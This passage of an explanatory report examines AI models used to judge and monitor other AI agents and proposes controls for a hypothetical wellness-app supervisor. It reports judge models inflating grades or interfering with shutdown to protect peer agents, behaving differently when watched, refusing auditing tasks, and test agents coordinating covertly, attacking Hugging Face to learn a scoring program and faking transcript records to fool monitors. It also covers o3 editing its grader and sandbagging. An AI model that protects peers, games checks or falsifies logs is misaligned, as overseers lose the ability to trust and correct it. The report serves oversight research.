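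Choosing a judge from another developer therefore reduces leniency more reliably than shared mistakes. To estimate *r*, an operator needs cases on which people have established the right verdict, and must count how often both judges get the same case wrong. Such cases are hard to obtain in ethics, as the disagreement among psychiatrists showed. Measuring how often the judges agree is not enough, because two judges will agree nearly all the time whether they are both excellent or both make the same mistakes.

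### When the verdict can shut another system down

In most of these experiments, a bad mark had no consequences for the system that received it, but in practice a company may retrain, restrict or replace that system. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested judges whose verdicts had such consequences. Peer-preservation is when a model acts, without being asked, to keep another model from being shut down.

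The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In one scenario, the model summarised a year of financial data for another AI agent and had to award a grade from A to C under company guidelines. The data showed steady losses, so the right grade was C, which triggered the agent's shutdown. In another scenario, the model scored 20 of an agent's outputs against a benchmark. The researchers had made sure that the agent deserved to fail, and the company would retire it if it scored below a threshold.

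The judge also learned about its past dealings with the agent from a company file or a memory summary. The record gave a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. In some versions, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) also mentioned the relationship.

All eight models showed some form of peer-preservation. It was stronger towards cooperative partners but also occurred towards uncooperative ones. Rates reached 99%, but that is the maximum across several behaviours, including interference with the shutdown itself, and not a rate of inflated scores. The researchers counted score inflation only above a baseline, since a model may misgrade poor work for ordinary reasons. Some models also behaved differently when they expected people to be watching, so an announced audit might make them look better than they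 are.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication, repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and partner. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own set-up. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* suggests that Google may have changed the model in the meantime. Specific rates may therefore go out of date quickly.

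One objection is that the researchers staged the conflict. They invented the companies, made the failures clear-cut and tied them to shutdown. They also gave the judge a trust score, which it could take as a hint that the relationship should count. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that peer-preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all" and that the models had read documents in their environment (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

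Her reply answers the charge that the models were following orders, but it doesn't fully answer the charge about hints, because the researchers wrote the documents. The models' behaviour towards uncooperative partners is a better answer, since a trust score of 2.1 is unlikely to prompt a favour. Real overseers may also meet such cues, for example if the wellness supervisor can read months of notes about how well an agent has cooperated. Because the experiment was staged, it is weaker evidence of how often this behaviour happens in service, but it is still reasonable evidence that it can happen.

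It is also unclear whether the models were acting out of solidarity with other AI systems, as the term "peer-preservation" suggests. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* tested this in four models by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who had the same history and would be fired after a low score. The models protected the employee about as much as the agent, with no significant difference. That fits a general reluctance to cause someone's loss, or a habit of generous marking when a job is at stake, at least as well as it fits loyalty to other AI systems. Potter and colleagues have since run tests with a human partner, in which the model had to choose between a person and an AI peer.

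Other results in the replication are also evidence against a single simple motive. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally misbehaved more, perhaps because their safety training carried over less well to new situations. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Both studies used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the scores from the transcripts, and the replication included a manual check of a random 50 of them.

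The two Claude models sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, and both studies counted those refusals separately. An open refusal is inconvenient for an operator but much safer than a false grade, because the operator knows that the agent still needs a judge.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a judge's stake would be to keep the work and the history identical and vary only the stated consequences. The comparison with a human employee comes close, since it changes only who suffers. The wellness company could run this test on 200 replies that its counsellors have already judged. It would tell the supervisor in some runs that nothing depends on the result, in others that the agent will receive more training, and in others that the company will retire the agent if more than 10 replies fail. Any difference between the verdicts would come from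 the stated consequence.

Such a test should include agents close to the threshold. The published grading scenarios used clear failures and included no such agents. If an agent has 11 failing replies and the limit is 10, one lenient verdict is enough for it to pass. The supervisor would then have missed 1 of the 11 failing replies, or about 9%. That is lower than its usual miss rate of 17%, so an auditor would have no reason to look further.

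## Investigations and monitoring in 2026 that relied on AI to judge AI

Researchers staged the conflicts in those tests, so the results don't show how an AI judge performs on real misconduct. An investigation published in August 2026 gives some evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to message one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

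Three outside researchers then made three visits to OpenAI's premises, totalling six days, to find out what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was under contract to METR. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

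### Why the investigators delegated the reading

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. At ten hours a novel, reading them would take one person about fifty years of full-time work.

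The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They chose a behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records, and had Sol search every transcript for it. Sol listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve such searches on the full set. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of it for several of the searches.

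Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR estimates that about 5% of the attacking agents ran on Sol and the rest on an unreleased OpenAI research model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The analyst was therefore judging copies of itself in some transcripts and another OpenAI model in nearly all the others.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

Some of the errors the investigators caught were ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

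A more worrying error was that the first search for deception missed faked records. Some of the attacking agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to replace a command's output with their own text. A later search aimed at tampering found it in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board.

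The analysts were also too charitable. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, labeled to look like routine diagnostics, to a private Hugging Face code repository. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had "approval from the board". This was the attackers' own message board, so the approval had come from other attackers.

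Sol seems to have picked up the attackers' point of view just by reading their reasoning. The judges in the earlier experiments changed their verdicts after a reply, but nobody was arguing with Sol. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own words from what the judge in Claude Code reads. The investigators could not do the same because they needed the agents' words to learn why they had attacked.

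The cause of the charitable accounts is unclear. Sol may have been lenient towards its own model family, may adopt the framing of almost any text it reads, or may have judged poorly. To help separate these explanations, investigators could give the same transcripts to another developer's model and compare both models' verdicts with people's.

The agents expected another language model to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fake the evidence it would see. OpenAI had not set up any such check. All the faked commands that METR found were small, obvious tests, but they still got into the transcripts that the investigators used. The agents had apparently not managed to edit those transcripts afterwards, but preventing edits to a log is little help if the output was already false when it was recorded.

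### What people checked and what they could not rule out

The investigators tested some of the analysts' work against known answers. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the analysts helped to reconstruct the times from clues such as a displayed clock. To test this method, the investigators hid known times and predicted them from the surrounding ones. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

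Another check showed that the transcripts left out most of the attack. On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. To test how much of the attack these covered, they picked 100 messages at random and asked an analysis agent to find the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack. The agent found the sources of only three, while OpenAI searched more carefully and found six, so the agent had missed half of those in the transcripts. OpenAI then provided a much larger set of transcripts. When the investigators repeated the test on this set with a more thorough search, the agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them.

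People also read many of the messages directly, along with selected passages from many transcripts. The analysts had flagged most of those passages, so this reading was better at catching the analysts' false alarms than their misses.

These checks show fairly well whether the analysts could find events and put them in order, but much less about whether they judged the events correctly. Some of the report's findings therefore deserve more confidence than others. Anyone with access to the messages can recount them. But the finding that agents only rarely thought about hiding from humans depends largely on Sol's searches turning up little, and a lenient analyst would produce the same result. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that such thoughts were rare, and their own monitoring, still under way, had found nothing notable by then. METR accepts that its searches could have missed clearer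 cases.

The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. They noticed no specific lie, but were not confident they would have noticed one. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was off limits, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to protect those agents.

Investigators could narrow this uncertainty by planting transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and measuring what share of them the analyst misses in each search. This would not settle whether the analyst is lying, because a dishonest analyst might recognise the planted transcripts and report only those.

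Albergotti reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", and concludes that using AI to check AI currently falls short and may need government-sized investment. The investigators are more positive. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that they themselves could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Their view seems right for the counts and the order of events, but the analysts' work on the agents' motives and honesty is better treated as a source of leads.

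### The investigators' ties to OpenAI

OpenAI controlled the investigators' access as well as supplying the model that did most of their reading. METR discloses the terms in some detail:

- METR took no payment. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. They left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how well the company had investigated the incident itself.
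- METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.
- OpenAI limited the report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred.
- OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The investigators also admit in a footnote that a report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this possibility affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

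In their defence, the investigators say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. A statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators add that OpenAI answered their questions openly, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited them back when the evidence proved incomplete. More broadly, they argue that companies share such information voluntarily, so it is worth not giving them reasons to stop.

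Critics reply that this is not independence, because a company that can redact a report, choose its dates and decline to invite the same investigators again can influence what they write, even if it never threatens anyone. Some critics want investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Critics also object to using a model that took part in the attack as the analyst, because it should not be trusted if AI systems really were protecting each other.

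The report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, which is evidence against wholesale suppression. But the admission concerns wording and emphasis, which readers cannot assess without seeing the private drafts. The agreed scope matters at least as much, because investigators can answer its seven questions honestly without addressing whether the company's safeguards failed.

### A test on transcripts that people had labelled

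Nobody knows how many violations Sol missed, because people had not labelled the Hugging Face transcripts. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran a pilot study on transcripts that did have labels. These came from METR, which had recorded advanced models working on its test tasks and whose reviewers labelled some of the records for misconduct in 2025. Hall and Thompson asked AI models to find the cases the reviewers had labelled.

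The results cover two kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to get a good score. For example, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for a programming-contest problem. It found that it shared a code library with the program that graded it, and changed the scoring function to pass every submission. Sandbagging means deliberately hiding an ability, for instance to keep testers from restricting a model for a dangerous skill.

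The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor can be made more or less suspicious, so comparing them fairly means counting the violations each one catches at the same false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

The figure for sandbagging may be too optimistic for real cases. In most of the examples, someone had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might leave fewer signs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from ordinary ones. The labels are also limited, since any misconduct that fooled the human reviewers would count as acceptable behaviour.

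Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have solved the problem, but they stayed close to METR's original wording to compare results. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem with Sol, whose safety filters, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave them access without the filters.

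These problems are likely to recur because an auditor has to read material that developers train models to avoid. A wellness supervisor that refused to read conversations about suicide would miss the ones that most need review. An operator can remove a judge's safeguards so that it will read such material, but this also removes a control on the judge.

### Why most flags can be wrong

As with the wellness supervisor, most of an auditor's flags can be mistaken when violations are rare. Suppose an auditor with these error rates reads 10,000 transcripts and 1% of them contain sandbagging. It catches 80 of the 100 bad transcripts. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, or 5%. Only 80 of its 575 flags, about 14%, are correct.

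| Share of transcripts that are bad | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | under 2% |

Catching more violations would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the auditor caught all 100 bad transcripts in the middle row, about 17% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would raise that share much more.

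The Hugging Face investigators got false alarms when they searched for agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct. Sol reported ten examples, of which three to six were genuine. None of those agents tried to alert anyone.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate works by correcting for the auditor's known error rates:

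estimated share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false-alarm rate)

In the 1% example, the auditor flags 5.75% of the transcripts. The formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.01, the correct 1%, without requiring any single flag to be reliable.

The method needs an accurate false-alarm rate, however, especially when misconduct is rare. Suppose the rate was 5% on the labelled transcripts but is 6% on the new ones, perhaps because the agents now do different work. The auditor would flag 6.74% of the new transcripts, and anyone still using the old rate would estimate that 2.3% were bad, more than double the true share. The method is therefore safer for measuring common behaviour than rare behaviour, unless people regularly check a fresh sample by hand.

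Another way to reduce false alarms is to send flagged transcripts to a second judge. If the second judge were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would keep 64 of the 80 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 mistaken ones. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining flags would then be right, but the system would miss 36 of the 100 violations instead of 20. The improvement would be smaller if the two judges tended to make the same errors.

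### How AI companies monitor their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI use layered monitoring for the AI agents that write code inside their companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems using the companies' own publications. An AI monitor reads an agent's session, further software filters and summarises what it flags, and people review a small share of the cases. At Anthropic, people review about 30 summaries a week. OpenAI says its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes, and produced roughly 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months.

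Of the four researchers, one is from the University of Oxford, one is from the risk-management group SaferAI and two are independent. They applied safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI company. They used one method to check whether the published rules make clear who is responsible for what, and another to identify how each control could fail, for example by acting too late. They used a third to find ways in which ordinary work could gradually weaken controls even if every part works as designed.

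Late review was one of the main hazards. The monitors read each session after it ends, so a warning may arrive after a colleague has approved the agent's code. A company can also spot the danger in time but act too late because its procedure for stopping the agent is slow.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published documents name no person or team responsible for keeping access policies up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents. The documents name a role that can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no role that can withdraw it. The companies may well have assigned these responsibilities internally, but outsiders cannot check, even for the catastrophic risk assessment, which Californian law requires.

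Monitors can also become outdated when a company upgrades the agents they watch, because the agents' behaviour changes at once while the monitor's settings still fit the old model. In the wellness service, the supervisor might have learned to catch agents that tell users to stop taking a drug. If a new model hints at the same advice by asking "Have you thought about how you'd feel without it?", the supervisor may miss it until someone tests the supervisor again.

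Other changes weaken oversight slowly. Staff delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, grant more exceptions, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision can be reasonable, but together they reduce scrutiny. Human reviewers also tend to read an agent's explanation along with its code, so they may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of checking what it did, much as Sol adopted the attackers' view.

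Carlucci and colleagues list things that could go wrong but do not estimate how likely they are. They worked from public documents without observing any company at work, and they note that other analysts would probably have found a somewhat different set of hazards. Their method for gradual decline also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to. They used language models to suggest and group some of the hazards, then treated the results as candidates for a company to check against its own records. They recommend that companies regularly publish summary figures, such as how long it takes to act on an alert, and give the full data to a designated auditor.

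Monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI has had gaps in coverage. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR evaluators working inside Anthropic found that its internal monitoring covered only Claude Code and missed every call to a subagent, which is an agent that another agent starts for part of a job. OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' reasoning, did not detect the Hugging Face attack because they were not running on the hacking tests that led to it. OpenAI's figure of 99.9% may still have been accurate, because it referred to internal coding traffic and may not have counted those tests. A company that reports its coverage also needs to say which activity it counted.

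## How to build a gate around an overseer

Public documents about AI agents describe what the agents can do in much more detail than who checks their work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examines 63 such documents, most of them research papers. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described the records it left. Only four clearly described a checker independent of the agent, two clearly described a way to undo harm, and one clearly described a way for people to contest a decision. A single coder made these judgements, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Even so, anyone building a gate around an overseer has few complete examples to copy.

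### What published designs include

The imaginary wellness service resembles Copewell, an app that gives its ethics supervisor broad powers. The supervisor overrides the agents with a crisis response when a user seems to be at risk, flags replies that imply clinical expertise, redirects conversations that drift towards diagnosis, and checks that the agents handle data as promised.

Yenikent and colleagues limit the supervisor's crisis response to a fixed structure, which includes an acknowledgement of what the user said and contact details for crisis services in the user's country. They describe no similar limit on the supervisor's other interventions, no way for a person to override it, and no appeal or audit of its verdicts. Copewell also promises that only the user and the AI system can access conversations, which protects users from curious staff but prevents outsiders from checking the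 supervisor.

The company tested how well the system detects problems but did not test any control on the supervisor. In an internal test, the system handled all 20 requests for medical advice and all 30 crisis scenarios correctly. Yenikent and colleagues report no inappropriate escalations but also say the system tended to treat exaggerated frustration as a crisis, which is a reason to treat the perfect scores with caution.

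*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) separates detecting a problem from acting on it. A "Sentinel" reads the messages that AI agents exchange and raises alerts. A "Coordinator" sets the Sentinel's policies and decides whether to quarantine an agent. Gosmar and Dahl tested a prototype on 1,000 invented messages, half of them attacks such as hidden instructions or attempts to extract private data. With Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, the Sentinel caught 83.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the harmless messages. At that rate, the wellness service would wrongly flag more than 1,100 acceptable replies a day. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless messages difficult to classify.

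Adding four simple text-matching rules as a second detector made this Sentinel worse, because they caught no attack that Gemma had missed and raised the false-alarm rate to 16.8%. The problem went away when only the two most precise rules could act alone and Gemma decided everything else. The rules did catch extra attacks when combined with Qwen3 8B, a more cautious model. An operator therefore has to test a combination of detectors as a whole.

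The prototype writes every message and alert to a log that software can add to but not rewrite, and the Coordinator announces its decisions to all the agents. The Coordinator quarantines agents automatically after serious alerts, so a false alarm can silence an agent before anyone has looked at the case. Gosmar and Dahl recommend that people be able to override interventions, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that nothing monitors the Sentinels.

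*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) offers engineers and ethics reviewers a list of measures for use in training. One is to benchmark and document the capabilities of any AI oversight system. Others let people pause or reverse automated decisions, send morally ambiguous cases to a human, and allow users to contest restrictions. Prégent and Grinbaum tried the materials in eleven training sessions and took informal notes on how participants used them. The sessions tested whether the list helps people think about a case, not whether the measures work as controls.

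An operator could also satisfy the benchmarking measure by publishing just one accuracy figure from easy cases. A useful benchmark for an ethics overseer would report misses and false alarms for each type of violation, the share of verdicts the overseer changes when argued with, and any difference in how it treats models from its own family.

### Ten controls for the wellness service

None of these designs is a complete gate, but together with the experiments on persuasion and bias, they suggest what one could contain. Each control below closes or narrows one route of manipulation.

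| Control | Route it closes or narrows |
|---|---|
| Limited inputs | An agent argues its case to the supervisor |
| Hidden authorship | The supervisor favours a reply because of who wrote it |
| Fixed set of verdicts | The supervisor sways counsellors with persuasive prose |
| Pre-approved wording | The supervisor sways users with its own messages |
| No power to change its own instructions or the agents' goals | The supervisor extends its influence, or an agent talks it into doing so |
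| Versioned changes with approval from outside the product team | The company steers users through the supervisor's policy |
| Second judge of different origin | An agent exploits one model's leniency or blind spots |
| Logs the supervisor cannot edit | The supervisor or the company hides a slanted pattern |
| Appeal | A slanted verdict stands because nobody affected can challenge it |
| Human stop | Manipulation continues after someone has noticed it |

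### What the supervisor reads

A small program outside the supervisor assembles the supervisor's inputs. For each draft reply, it passes on the recent conversation, the reply and the policy. It leaves out the agent's private reasoning and any note defending the reply. It also removes the agent's record of cooperation and its number of flags, because a supervisor given this information may be more lenient toward an agent that is close to retirement. The user's subscription plan is left out too, since the supervisor doesn't need it.

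An agent can still put an argument to the supervisor in the reply itself, but the user will see it too. This restriction means the supervisor will sometimes lack a fact that would excuse the reply. The agent can supply that fact after the reply has been held, under the rule that ties a change of verdict to evidence.

The same program hides authorship by removing the agent's name, model and developer. It leaves the wording alone because the supervisor in this service has to judge it. Hiding the labels is easy but probably removes only part of the bias, since the supervisor may still recognise a familiar style or share the agent's beliefs.

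### What the supervisor may say

The supervisor can return one of three verdicts. "Pass" sends the reply to the user, "hold" keeps it back, and "crisis" replaces it with the crisis message and alerts a counsellor. The gate treats any other output as a hold. Any reasons the supervisor writes go into the log for auditors, and counsellors don't see them before making their own judgement.

Clinicians approve a short list of messages in advance, and the gate sends the user the one that matches the supervisor's verdict. Users never read the supervisor's own prose, which protects them from persuasion and careless predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how an AI system that is free to phrase its own forecast may choose wording that makes the forecast come true. For example, a supervisor that told an anxious user "you seem close to a panic attack" might help to cause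 one.

The theoretical case for such narrow output comes from work on "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that an oracle could manipulate people through its answers into giving it more control. For the worst case, they assume an extremely intelligent oracle that wants to escape and at least one possible answer that would get it out. If that oracle could give any answer, it would give that one. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, so it can't give the dangerous one.

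The argument depends on the list, not on the oracle's motives, so it is useful for an overseer whose motives nobody can verify. The wellness supervisor is much less capable than the imagined oracle, and there is no reason to think it would try to escape. But limiting its output to "hold" still prevents it from writing a persuasive case against free clinics.

Information theory gives a rough measure of how narrow this channel is. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among three verdicts carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. A freely written 50-word warning takes up roughly 2,400 bits as ordinary computer text.

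A single verdict carries little information, but a thousand can carry up to 1,585 bits, enough for about 200 characters of text. If the supervisor had to keep to a normal mix of 98% passes, 1% holds and 1% crises, the limit would fall to about 160 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise warn that their oracles' answers may be safe one at a time but dangerous in combination. They therefore want an oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing from planning a series. For the wellness service, this would mean never training the supervisor on long-term results such as how many users renew.

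The main worry is that the supervisor can steer users without any secret message, just by choosing which replies to hold, even if each verdict is defensible on its own.

Auditors therefore need to look for patterns in the supervisor's decisions. They could write 400 pairs of replies that differ only in whether they recommend a free clinic or the premium plan, and submit the two replies in each pair on different days. Suppose the supervisor treats both replies the same way in 375 pairs and holds only one reply in each of the other 25. If it holds the clinic reply in 20 of those 25, it is probably slanted against the clinic. A supervisor with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time. The test would not show whether the slant came from the policy, the model or a legitimate concern about clinics, but it would show auditors where to look.

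Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, offers a way to score the supervisor fairly. The oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when an automatic system hides its answer from everyone and later checks whether it was right. Since nobody reads the rewarded answers, making them persuasive can't increase its reward. The wellness service could do something similar with a random sample of replies, including both held and passed ones. Counsellors would judge those replies without seeing the supervisor's verdicts, and the company would score the supervisor only on that sample.

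### What the supervisor may change

The supervisor can read its instructions but has no password or tool for editing them, and it can't edit the agents' instructions either. It may hold a reply that pushes the premium plan, but it can't tell the agent to recommend something else in future. Copewell's supervisor can redirect conversations, a broader power that the gate would allow only through approved messages.

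An instruction such as "do not exceed your role" is a weaker way to set these limits. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested safety instructions placed at the start of a small model's input. The instructions protected well against attempts to get harmful answers when the attack followed soon afterwards. The protection weakened as more text from old books was inserted in between, until the model did worse than it did with the same padding and no instructions. The main results come from a 4-billion-parameter model, and the tests used harmful requests, not ethical verdicts. Still, a supervisor that reads months of conversation may have a similar problem, whereas withholding a password from it doesn't become less effective as the conversation grows longer.

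The company can still change the supervisor's policy. The gate keeps every version of the policy and accepts a new one only with a signature from someone outside the product team. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on AI agents in a simulated market, used a similar arrangement. Its public rule file listed the permitted penalties, and the enforcing program could do only what the file allowed. The program also recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.

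A fingerprint shows that the policy changed, but not whether the change was good. If the product team proposes to classify "unverified outside services" as a safety risk, the approver should have the supervisor judge the paired replies under both the old and new versions. A sudden rise in holds on replies that mention free clinics would show the effect of a line that looks cautious. The approver should repeat this test when the company replaces the supervisor's underlying model, since a new model can change verdicts even if the policy stays the same.

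### Who checks the verdicts

A second judge, built on another developer's model, reads the same inputs without seeing the first verdict. To limit the cost, it reads every held reply, every reply in a conversation about medication, and a random tenth of the rest. If the judges disagree, the reply stays on hold and a counsellor decides. The judges cannot message each other. Using another developer's model reduces the risk of family leniency, but the two judges may still miss the same violations.

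The gate writes the log, so the record doesn't depend on what the overseer reports. The log covers passes as well as holds, and each entry contains the inputs, both verdicts, the policy version and a reference number. An administrator could rewrite an ordinary file on the company's server. The gate could send a copy of each entry, or at least its fingerprint, to a computer that the company doesn't control, so that changes can be detected.

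Such a log would break a promise like Copewell's. A compromise is to keep the verdicts readable but encrypt the conversations, so that opening a conversation takes two authorised reviewers acting together. They would do so for appeals and for random audits that users had agreed to when they signed up. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly recommends giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of one record, each showing only what that group needs.

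When the gate holds a reply, it notifies the user and gives them the reference number so they can ask for a person to review the decision. Without that notice, users can't appeal because they don't know anything is missing. The notice doesn't help when the supervisor wrongly passes a reply, because the user sees only advice that appears approved. A separate button for reporting bad advice would cover some of those cases.

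Finally, the counsellor on duty can suspend the supervisor at any time, and the gate then ignores its verdicts. To avoid leaving the agents unsupervised, the service switches to a restricted mode in which they offer only approved exercises and a counsellor handles anything urgent. It also switches to this mode if the supervisor crashes. Staff should practise suspending the supervisor, because people may hesitate to press a stop button if they don't know what will happen next.

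### How planted cases measure the miss rate

Reviewers can also use the gate to measure what the supervisor misses. They write conversations that contain known violations and mix them into the supervisor's normal queue. The gate records the verdicts and ensures that nothing from the test reaches a real user.

Suppose the supervisor misses a share *p* of violations. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent planted cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest miss rate that fits reasonably well with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

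*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. If the true miss rate were above this bound, a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Planted violations, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Copewell's perfect score on 30 crisis scenarios is therefore compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%. The true bound is somewhat higher, because some of the 30 scenarios were harmless exaggerations included to test for false alarms. In the Sentinel test, Gemma caught all 100 attempts to extract private data, so its miss rate for attacks like those could be as high as 3%.

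Even a small set of planted cases can expose a poor supervisor. One that misses 17% of violations would catch 30 in a row only about 0.4% of the time. The 3/*n* rule applies only when the supervisor misses no cases. After one miss in 100 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 4.7%.

The calculation is valid only if planted cases resemble real ones. If reviewers plant only blatant violations, the bound doesn't apply to subtle ones. Thirty versions of the same sentence also don't count as 30 independent cases. A supervisor that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so planted cases should look like ordinary traffic. Reviewers could base them on real violations, with the personal details changed, and retire each one before it ends up in training data.

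The mix of cases matters too. Suppose 295 of 300 planted cases involve suicide and five involve steering users towards the premium plan. If the supervisor catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1% for the whole set but about 45% for steering. Reviewers should calculate a bound for each type of violation. They should also plant acceptable replies to measure false alarms.

### One case, and one failure

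Suppose a user writes that her antidepressant makes her feel flat and asks whether she could skip it at weekends. The encouraging agent drafts this reply: "Plenty of people take weekends off. Try it and see how you feel." In a private note attached for the supervisor, it claims that her doctor is relaxed about missed doses.

The gate removes the note and the agent's name, and gives the supervisor the conversation, the draft and version 41 of the policy. The supervisor returns "hold". The gate sends the user an approved message: "I can't advise on changing a prescribed medicine. A pharmacist or the person who prescribed it can help." The message includes a reference number and a link to request a review.

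The second judge passes the draft because it reads "try it" as a suggestion, not an instruction. A counsellor then judges the draft without seeing either verdict and decides it is medication advice and should stay on hold. The log records all of this, and the user has waited only for the supervisor's verdict.

A week later, another user makes the same complaint. This time the agent writes, "Someone once told me that weekends off brought her spark back. What would that be like for you?" Both judges pass the message because it doesn't tell the user to do anything. The user skips his tablets, becomes dizzy and reports the advice.

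The gate failed to protect him. The supervisor had caught all 100 planted cases on medication, which suggested a miss rate below 3%, but every case contained direct advice. The second judge didn't help because it made the same mistake.

The gate does make the failure easier to investigate. The reviewers use the reference number to open the conversation and see that the supervisor received the full reply and passed it under version 41. They write 20 new cases that encourage a change of medication through stories, questions and hints. The supervisor passes 13 of them, and the second judge passes 9 of those 13.

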